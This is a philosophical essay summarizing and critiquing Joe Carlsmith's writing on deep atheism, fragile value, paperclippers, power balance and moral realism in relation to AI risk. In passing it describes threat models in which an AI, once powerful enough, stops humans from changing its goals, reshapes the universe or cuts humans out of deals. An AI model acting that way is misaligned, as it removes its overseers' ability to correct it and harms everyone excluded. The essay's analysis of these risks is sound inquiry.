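The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, is also an atheist, but he is more hopeful about the universe and calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He says the laws of physics don't look friendly, but they allow tiny physical systems such as people to understand their surroundings and make them safer. People can find simple, powerful theories, and living things can maintain and reproduce themselves. Immune systems and courts protect small areas of safety. Several billion people will be well fed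 for most of their lives, learn to read and live past seventy. Nielsen thinks we shouldn't take this for granted, because we can easily imagine universes in which nobody could understand or control anything.

Optimistic cosmism is compatible with much of deep atheism, because a universe indifferent to people can still let them build good places. The same laws of nature would also let a machine understand and control its surroundings to make paperclips. Nielsen sees a similar danger in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly the idea that many civilizations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If this is true, the properties of the universe that let us build safe places also ensure that we lose them. Nielsen says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism.

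Nielsen also has doubts about the name "deep atheism". People tell him that the question is about the character of the universe, not about atheism, and he expects this to stop the term from catching on. Someone can believe in God and think that God is cruel. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis feared this after his wife died, and Nielsen counts him as a deep atheist for a while, though he still believed in God. Einstein was an atheist or close to it, but he had great confidence that the universe was orderly and that people could understand it. Nielsen suggests "cosmic pessimist" as an alternative, though he isn't satisfied with it. "Pessimist" would suit his own description of deep atheism, which includes the belief that reality is hostile. It would suit Carlsmith's argument from priors less well, because that argument leads only to indifference.

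In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith defends a form of deep atheism that he calls humanism. He pictures people tending a campfire in a vast darkness, and argues that you can love or revere reality without trusting it. He worries about how much control deep atheism can lead people to seek, including over one another, rather than about whether it takes the darkness too seriously.

### Fragile value

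In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's trust in human hearts is consistent with his other beliefs. One of these is the fragility of value, the claim that leaving out even one part of human values could make the future nearly worthless. For example, without boredom, people might repeat one perfect experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A future with everything except consciousness would have nobody to enjoy it.

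The best general argument Carlsmith has found for fragility is extremal Goodhart, the tendency of two goals that agree in ordinary cases to diverge when one of them is optimized to an extreme. Suppose, for example, that value is pleasure multiplied by novelty, and that an AI has a slightly wrong goal that counts only pleasure. As long as novelty is fixed at 1, the AI ranks all the options correctly, and no test would reveal the mistake. If the AI can instead divide 10 units between pleasure and novelty, it puts all 10 into pleasure, which gives a value of 10 × 0 = 0. An equal split would have given 5 × 5 = 25.

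However, the result depends on what kind of mistake the AI makes. If it maximized the square of pleasure multiplied by novelty, it would overrate pleasure but still choose about 3.3 units of novelty alongside 6.7 of pleasure, for a value of about 22. And if value were pleasure *plus* novelty, ignoring novelty wouldn't reduce the total, because every division adds up to 10. The AI researcher Katja Grace made a related point that human faces are "fragile" too, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, but AI systems trained to produce pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose.

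Carlsmith focuses on what follows if value is fragile and doesn't try to settle whether it is. He says a proper argument would have to explain when and why pursuing a slightly wrong goal leads to different results from pursuing the right one. Yudkowsky expects a single AI to become vastly more powerful than everyone else and reshape the universe to suit its goals. If those goals have to be exactly right, we have to be extremely careful about who or what is in charge.

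### Are humans paperclippers to one another?

A paperclipper is a powerful agent that pursues something we consider worthless, such as paperclips. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become paperclippers partly because nothing corrects a goal the way reality corrects a false belief. If you believe a bridge is safe and it isn't, you may fall into the river. But if an AI's goals agree with ours in every case we test and differ elsewhere, nothing comparable happens to it. Once the AI is powerful enough to stop us from changing it, it could reflect on its goals and end up valuing almost anything.

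Carlsmith asks why this doesn't apply to people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, predicts that the first AI minds will be a mess with no clearly separate goal, and that what they eventually do will depend on the details of how they sort themselves out. Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like us. If no moral facts constrain reflection, people who start from slightly different places could also end up with very different values.

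Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. On Yudkowsky's account of fragility, if they still felt this way after reflection, they would effectively be paperclippers relative to him. Carlsmith also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. Under almost every theory, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might lead to everyone singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Two egoists would conflict even without a philosophical disagreement, because each wants everything for himself.

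You could conclude that only you can be trusted with the future, and perhaps only your present self, since reading a book, falling in love or even feeling unwell might slightly change your values by next year.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion but does not endorse it, and he says it isn't Yudkowsky's view either. He thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips, even if they had total control. He wouldn't choose a universe of experience machines, but he would give up a lot to have it instead of paperclips. A reader who returned to the essay two years later still valued it for spelling out that if optimizing for anything except your own exact values is disastrous, other people with enough power should frighten you about as much as a paperclipper would. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain how people differ from a paperclipper.

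The obvious reason to expect human values to converge is that people have similar bodies and genes, think in similar ways and share much of their upbringing. Yudkowsky has written that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being one. Readers disagree about how much convergence Yudkowsky expects, and he wanted CEV to fail safely if it found none. Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He doesn't deny that people are similar, but nobody has shown how much similarity is enough for convergence. Everyone's values might end up in a small part of the space of possible goals, and people could still hate one another's ideal worlds.

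One reader suggested that we exaggerate our differences because we focus too much on theories. People argue about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but they might act much more alike if they actually had to decide. If our theories are mostly ways of justifying shared instincts, a person who became very powerful might change the theory and keep the instincts. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone would reshape the universe to fit their stated philosophy. But the evidence for it comes from familiar situations, where different moral theories still largely agree about what to do. Some of the instincts we share, such as favoring our own children, also set us against one another.

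It is also not obvious that a human would always be a safer choice than an AI. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post that began as a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, calls it a close choice between the extrapolated volition of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human. This is one person's judgment, and nobody has extrapolated either volition. But it shows that someone worried about AI can doubt that being human makes the decisive difference.

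A better reply is that people can care about what others want without wanting the same things. You may dislike opera and still want your sister to be able to hear it. If part of what you value is that other people get what they value, your goal refers to theirs, and more power would help you give them what they want. The two goals therefore wouldn't diverge, even when pursued to extremes.

This doesn't require everyone to converge, but the pointer must survive reflection and have enough weight against the other things you want. Not everyone's values include one, and some people want others to suffer, as in Cederborg's example of the 1 percent who want to create a hell. You would also have to decide whether to follow what your sister wants now or what she would want after reflection, and Carlsmith has argued that reflection may not give even one person a single answer. The reply works best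 for a person who is kind and doesn't mind letting others make what look like mistakes.

### The balance of power

Carlsmith thinks we should be wary of judging people, or AIs, by what they would do with the entire universe. Almost nobody would meet that standard, and our way of living together, he says, involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out". People have never all had the same goals. They get along partly because they share some norms, but also because laws, incentives and limits on power stop anyone from imposing their ideal world on everyone else. Carlsmith therefore shifts attention from whether an AI's values match ours to whether anyone has enough power for a mismatch to be catastrophic.

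A reader's example shows why this helps. Suppose everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. Each person would be a terrible dictator from everyone else's point of view, yet they could all support an AI that feeds everybody, because it would include each person's values without putting any one person's values in control.

But Carlsmith doesn't think dividing power is enough. AI could upset the present balance of power, and a world shared by a staple-maximizer and a thumbtack-maximizer might have no room for people. If humans had nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves, the AIs could make a deal that excluded them. Having many AIs with different values wouldn't necessarily mean that any of them cared about people, especially if nobody had tried to make them care. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those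 values, though they don't need a dictator's power.

In a comment on *An even deeper atheism* on January 11, 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed that people would probably do badly if everyone powerful were indifferent to them. But he suspected that people were relying on a stronger claim, that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for us. If humans' values also differ from one another, that claim would imply that ordinary population growth is bad for each of us, since it reduces our share of power. Barnett doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He also doubted that 8 billion humans would be better for him than 80 billion human-level agents, 90 percent of them AIs, unless the AIs were warlike or banded together against humans.

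Another reader replied that population growth isn't a fair test, because ordinary people overlap in what they want. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care about others at least a little. The reader added that growth would be frightening if all the new people were sociopaths. The answer was that even selfish people have good reasons to trade, keep their promises and obey the law, since they will need others again. Adam Smith made this point about trade when he wrote that we don't rely on the baker's kindness for our dinner.

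Barnett is right that a difference in values doesn't by itself make newcomers harmful, and AIs that need to trade with us may be peaceful. But selfishness is safe in his examples because nobody is powerful enough to do without everyone else. If a baker could take your money without giving you bread, you would have to rely on his kindness to get any. The objection supports Carlsmith's emphasis on the balance of power, but it offers no reassurance about the case that worries Yudkowsky most, where one AI no longer needs us.

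Several readers went further and said they wouldn't trust even themselves with unlimited power. One pointed out that power corrupts, and said the only way he knew to make progress on hard moral questions was to talk with people who were roughly his equals. A dictator would have no equals, and so might lose the ability to reflect well when it mattered most. This undermines the idea that you, right now, are the only safe ruler. The objection doesn't require any moral facts, because if you expect that ruling the universe would make you do things you now find appalling, you already have a reason not to rule it.

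Some people expect the opposite. Even the most powerful humans have had to worry about rivals and death, and a ruler free of both might find they could be generous without losing anything. No human has ever been in that position, so we have little evidence either way. But the optimists would be betting everything on one person's character, and if they were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

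## Whether caring about goodness needs moral realism

The last section's worries about power depend on the assumption that a universe of paperclips would be a disaster. An anti-realist can say that it would be a disaster by human standards, but a paperclipper could say the same, by its own standards, about a universe of happy people. We prefer joy to paperclips because evolution and our upbringing happened to make us that way. If value depends on attitudes like these, no further fact makes ours better than the paperclipper's. Our conflict with it over the whole future would then be like a rivalry between football fans who support different teams because of where they grew up.

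Some realists think this would make ethics pointless. Derek Parfit, a leading defender of non-naturalist realism, wrote in a passage Carlsmith quotes that if all facts were natural facts, he and many other moral philosophers "would have wasted much of our lives". People can go on wanting to help others whatever they think about metaethics. The worry is that when anti-realists ask whether they *should* go on wanting it, they seem to have nothing to consult except what they already want.

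### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis turned this into a worry about power in *The Abolition of Man*. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith finds the book philosophically sloppy in places but takes its warning seriously.

Lewis used the Chinese word *Tao* for an objective moral law that he thought cultures everywhere had recognized. A Roman father who believes in the Tao, and teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country, is passing on what he takes to be the truth. Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father doesn't believe the lesson but teaches it because he finds it useful for sons to believe, Lewis compares him to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

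Lewis then imagined a future generation with the science to give its descendants any values it liked. A few hundred "conditioners" would rule over billions of people who came later. Because they could decide whether anyone would feel a sense of duty again, they would no longer feel bound by duty themselves and would probably act for their own pleasure. Lewis concluded that rulers are always tyrants unless they firmly believe in objective values that bind them as well as their subjects.

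Carlsmith accepts much of this. He finds it worryingly plausible that advanced AI will let one generation settle the values of the future. The programmers of CEV remind him of the conditioners, and a worldwide vote wouldn't remove the problem, because the voters would still be few compared with everyone who came after them. He also agrees that if there is an objective morality, it would be terrible to lose sight of it through a mistaken theory. A realist who trains an AI can think of the work as helping it see something true, while an anti-realist seems able to appeal only to what they want.

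He also admits that anti-realists have trouble distinguishing moral argument from conditioning. If you and a paperclipper disagree about ultimate ends, and there is no truth to discover about them, then arguing for happiness can look like one more way of altering its mind to suit you. Influencing others only in ways they would already approve of is hard to apply to a small child, because when you teach her to share, she probably has no settled outlook to consult. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly unformed too, and that friends, lovers and artists help to shape one another.

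Carlsmith denies that this makes the conditioners tyrants. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who wants paperclips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. Creating Bob instead of Alice is different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain. Knowing what Bob would choose doesn't make him less free. He can think for as long as he likes, and nothing stops him from making paperclips except that he would rather not. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. If causes did take away freedom, people shaped by nature alone would be just as unfree, and nobody could blame the conditioners for that.

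One reader pointed out that Lewis began his book with a school textbook, and schools change the values of children who already exist. The examples of Bob and Alice don't help with that case, and they help little with AI, as Carlsmith admits, because developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting a network that may already have values. This could be closer to rewiring Alice than to creating Bob.

For such cases, Carlsmith relies on ordinary norms about consent, understanding, the freedom to walk away and the method of influence. He would be happy for a paperclipper to try to persuade him with thought experiments, but not for it to adjust his neurons. If the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children were a dart that permanently made him kind, Carlsmith thinks it would be permissible to fire it, but not to fire it at a law-abiding neighbor who stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard.

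These norms are a better answer to Lewis than the case of Bob and Alice, because we would need them even if realism were true. Knowing the correct values wouldn't entitle anyone to pin people down and reprogram them. An anti-realist can oppose that as firmly as Lewis did, but can't prove to a determined tyrant that he is making a mistake. Whether a realist could prove it depends on how people learn moral facts.

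### A dilemma about moral knowledge

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith raises a problem for non-naturalist realists. If moral facts never affect the natural world, they had no influence on your moral intuitions, because everything that shaped those intuitions, from evolution to your parents' opinions, is part of that world. Your intuitions could still be true, but only by luck, and the paperclipper's could be the true ones instead. Comparing the two sets of values for consistency or simplicity wouldn't settle the matter, since the paperclipper's might do well on both counts. The philosopher Sharon Street raised a similar problem about evolution and moral belief in 2006.

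Some realists reply that our beliefs can match the moral facts without any contact with them. They argue that evolution made us think of pain as bad because it usually accompanies injury. Since pain *is* bad, evolution led us to a true belief. But this assumes we already know pain is bad. A paperclipper could use the same argument to say that its programmers led it to a true belief, since they made it value paperclips and paperclips *are* good.

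Parfit held that moral truths have "no ontological implications", meaning that nothing needs to exist, inside or outside space and time, to make them true. In an earlier essay, *The despair of normative realism bot*, Carlsmith calls this view obscure. He finds it telling that the philosopher John Skorupski, who holds a similar view, calls his normative facts "irreal". Even if Parfit is right, it is still unclear why beliefs produced by evolution should match truths that had no influence on evolution.

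Suppose instead that reason does give us access to moral facts. This would make sense of how realists talk about "recognizing" reasons and treat their intuitions as data. But aliens and AIs can reason too. We expect them to agree with us about mathematics, so we should expect them to agree with us about morality once they are intelligent enough. A paperclipper would discover what it really ought to make and lose interest in paperclips. Developers could stop worrying about an AI's values and just make sure it could reason. Carlsmith notes that few realists would bet on this.

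Many moral realists would say that the AIs would know what is good but might not care. People sometimes accept an argument that they should give more money away, and then keep the money. Carlsmith replies that moral facts would have to influence us by just the right amount, enough to change our beliefs but not enough to change our motives. He doesn't show that this is impossible, and the money example suggests that something like it happens.

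This is not much comfort, because an AI that knew it was wrong to kill us, and killed us anyway, would be as dangerous as one that had never heard of morality. Developers would still have to make it care about morality, which is the problem Yudkowsky thinks they already have. If the realist also stops claiming that goodness exists over and above nature, Carlsmith finds the view hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's. On both views, a clever AI would understand what humans mean by "good".

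### Could morality be like mathematics?

The reader who reviewed the essay two years later disliked this part most, and thought Carlsmith had not chosen the best version of realism. The reader would give moral claims a status like that of mathematical claims. On this view, numbers are accessible to us. Aliens might not use the same axioms as human mathematicians, but they would almost certainly count, and would probably develop something like a number line. Similarly, advanced agents who reasoned about how to treat one another might all reach some of the same moral conclusions.

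This does weaken the claim that moral knowledge requires a signal from outside nature. We know that 7 is prime, even though the number has no effect on anyone's brain. Carlsmith admits that a similar question of access arises for mathematics and consciousness, and that a full account of how we know about them might make the problem look less serious for morality. This is a large concession, because he regards the question of access as the strongest objection to realism.

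But as Carlsmith points out, we also expect paperclippers to agree with us about mathematics. Anyone who compares morality to mathematics should therefore expect them to agree with us about morality too, a prediction few realists want to rely on. We also have less reason to expect agreement about morality. Bad arithmetic causes trouble for any kind of mind, but breaking promises may cause none for an agent powerful enough not to need anyone else.

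Agreement about mathematics doesn't settle what anyone should do, either. Yudkowsky's imaginary superintelligence could tell the pebble-sorters which heaps were prime without wanting to build one. Mathematicians can study both Euclid's geometry and geometries that contradict it without choosing between them, but people who disagree about what to do with the future have to choose. If moral truths are like theorems, a paperclipper could know them all and keep making paperclips. The reader didn't deny this, and said that moral convergence of this kind would not solve the problem of AI risk.

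Carlsmith's dilemma therefore doesn't prove that realism is false, especially given his concession about mathematics. But realists still have to say how much moral agreement they expect from aliens and AIs. Expecting a lot is a risky prediction, but realists who expect little can't rely on moral facts to change a paperclipper's mind.

### Betting on realism

Lewis's claim that influence would be tyranny without the Tao is, at most, a reason to *hope* that the Tao exists. Carlsmith compares it to the argument that God must exist because life would otherwise be meaningless. In both cases, the alternative would be horrible, but that is no evidence that it is false. And if influence is in fact tyranny, believing in the Tao doesn't change that.

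A more careful realist might accept all this and still bet on realism. On this view, nothing matters if realism is false, so acting as if it is true can't be a mistake in that case. You should therefore act as if realism is true, however unlikely it is. Parfit made a related argument, modeled on Pascal's wager about God, that we ought to believe in irreducibly normative truths.

In "Against the normative realist's wager", Carlsmith imagines an angel called Martha who knows the truth about metaethics. She offers you a deal. If non-naturalist realism is true, she will give you $100. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1 percent chance that realism is true and a 99 percent chance that nihilism is true, so that there are no facts about what matters or what anyone should do.

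| | Realism is true (1%) | Nihilism is true (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if you accept | You get $100 | You, your family and 100 children burn |
| What it counts for in the wager | $100 | Nothing |

The deal is worth 0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × $0 = $1, so the wager tells you to accept. Carlsmith would refuse.

His simpler objection is that nobody should be certain that nothing could matter in a purely natural world. Suppose you give realism a 10 percent chance, nihilism 89 percent, and the possibility that things matter without realism 1 percent. Martha now shows you two buttons. The red one saves one life if realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. The red button is worth 0.1 lives. The blue one is worth 0.01 × N, because lives saved under nihilism count for nothing, so the buttons are equal when N is 10. If N were 9, you would have to choose a 10 percent chance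 of saving one person over a 90 percent chance of saving nine. Some people think things would matter more if realism were true, and if they would matter ten times as much, N has to reach 100 before the blue button is as good. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it saved only half a life on average.

He also objects that nihilism is different from indifference. If there are no facts about what you should do, then it isn't a fact that you should be indifferent to burning children. He imagines three tribes that guard their ancestors' temples. One believes that a god called Galumph floats above its temples, another believes that Galumph *is* the temples, and the third has stopped believing in Galumph but still loves its temples as much as before. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to one temple of each believing tribe if he can burn all thousand of the third tribe's temples. If the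 tribes consider only what protects Galumph, nobody has any reason to refuse. The third tribe objects to that criterion because it ignores their love for the temples. Similarly, if you consider only what would *matter*, you ignore everything you would still care about if nothing mattered.

The story shows that the wager works only for someone willing to ignore any concern that lacks a justification, and most people who think about Martha's first offer will find that they aren't willing to. If nihilism were true, caring would by definition be unjustified, and the story doesn't show otherwise.

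One reader, who used to describe himself as a kind of wagerer, said his reason was different, because he couldn't see how he would determine what matters unless realism were true. But realism would help him only if he had some access to the moral facts, and Carlsmith's dilemma calls that access into question. *Realism and Rationality*, a blog post critical of anti-realism, raises a related difficulty. Normative uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty about facts that bear on what we should do, and a committed anti-realist thinks there are no such facts. Anti-realists can still wonder what they would want after more reflection, but on Carlsmith's own account of idealization this may have no definite answer. Carlsmith isn't certain that anti-realism is true, so he can also be normatively uncertain in the usual sense.

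### Caring without a guarantee

Lewis also argued that the conditioners would be lost because, if they could decide whether people would go on feeling a sense of duty, their own sense of duty couldn't help them decide: "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Carlsmith thinks it can. If we could make ourselves love cruelty, we could refuse because loving it would lead us to create a cruel world, which we don't want. We would be judging by the values we have now, but he thinks that is all anyone can do and that it isn't confused. Lewis accused scientists of being too free with the words "only" and "mere". Carlsmith replies that Lewis is the one who assumes that natural things are *mere*. A person can believe that a cow is entirely part of nature without thinking of it as walking meat.

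A paperclipper could refuse in the same way to take a pill that would make it love people. Anti-realism therefore provides no neutral argument for joy over paperclips, which is a loss for anyone who hoped for one. But it doesn't follow that we are like the football fans, who may take the game less seriously once they realize they would have supported another team if they had grown up elsewhere. We may be more like parents, who don't usually love their child any less when they realize they would have loved a different child if they had had one. They care about the child, and that doesn't depend on whether a paperclipper would agree.

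Carlsmith finds one advantage of realism hard to dismiss. It better fits his deepest experiences of morality, which feel like perceptions of something that is already there and isn't up to him. It is unclear how much this proves, since jokes also seem funny in themselves, yet few people think funniness exists apart from anyone's sense of humor. Anti-realism is still "by far" his best guess, but he is less sure of it than some deep atheists he knows. He wants to make sure that people can notice and respond if some form of realism is true, which gives realists and anti-realists alike a reason not to fix the values of the future too soon.

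In "Loving a world you don't trust", Carlsmith also tries to keep something of the believer's attitude to the world without the belief that the world is good. He borrows a distinction from the psychologist Erich Fromm between a father's love, which depends on whether the child meets a standard, and a mother's love, which stays with a child who doesn't. These are archetypes, and either parent can love in either way. Both parents may agree that their five-year-old can't be trusted with money, but respond to that differently. G. K. Chesterton similarly described the world as a family fortress that one should be *less* willing to leave the more miserable it is. Carlsmith's favorite example is Prior Walter, a man with AIDS in Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, who reaches heaven and asks to go back to earth, although his illness will go with him. Carlsmith thinks this loyalty has limits,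 and that if there were a hell, we should destroy it.

One reader felt no such loyalty after reading Chesterton, and asked whether Carlsmith was describing his own psychology or telling other people how to feel. The reader recalled that Chinese rulers had encouraged their subjects to feel toward the sovereign what they felt toward their parents, and warned that emotions can mislead us outside the setting they came from. Carlsmith's loyalty avoids some of this danger because he doesn't expect anything good from the world in return. But as an anti-realist, he can only invite the reader to share it, and can't say that the reader has overlooked a fact.

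### Whether goodness can win

In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith asks whether agents who care about goodness would lose to agents who don't. He uses the word "goodness" loosely, for things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak, and asks only that we don't confuse it with power. His question arises whether or not moral realism is true, since goodness might not survive even if it is objective.

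Agents who care about goodness might be able to compete with a paperclipper, because they could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them. Carlsmith is more worried about agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy this, and couldn't make a deal to prevent it, because burning galaxies is what locusts like. Teaching locusts moral philosophy would help only if knowing what is good also made them care about it.

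Carlsmith doesn't think a universe of locusts would necessarily be empty. They would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that intelligent is conscious. But he wouldn't rely on this. He thinks the best futures probably require someone to prevent or restrain at least the locust-like values, and he is frightened by how much control that could take. It reminds him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. By Carlsmith's own norms, refusing to create a locust is easier to defend than rewriting the mind of an existing one. But somebody would still have to decide which values the future may contain, and they would be in much the same position as Lewis's conditioners.
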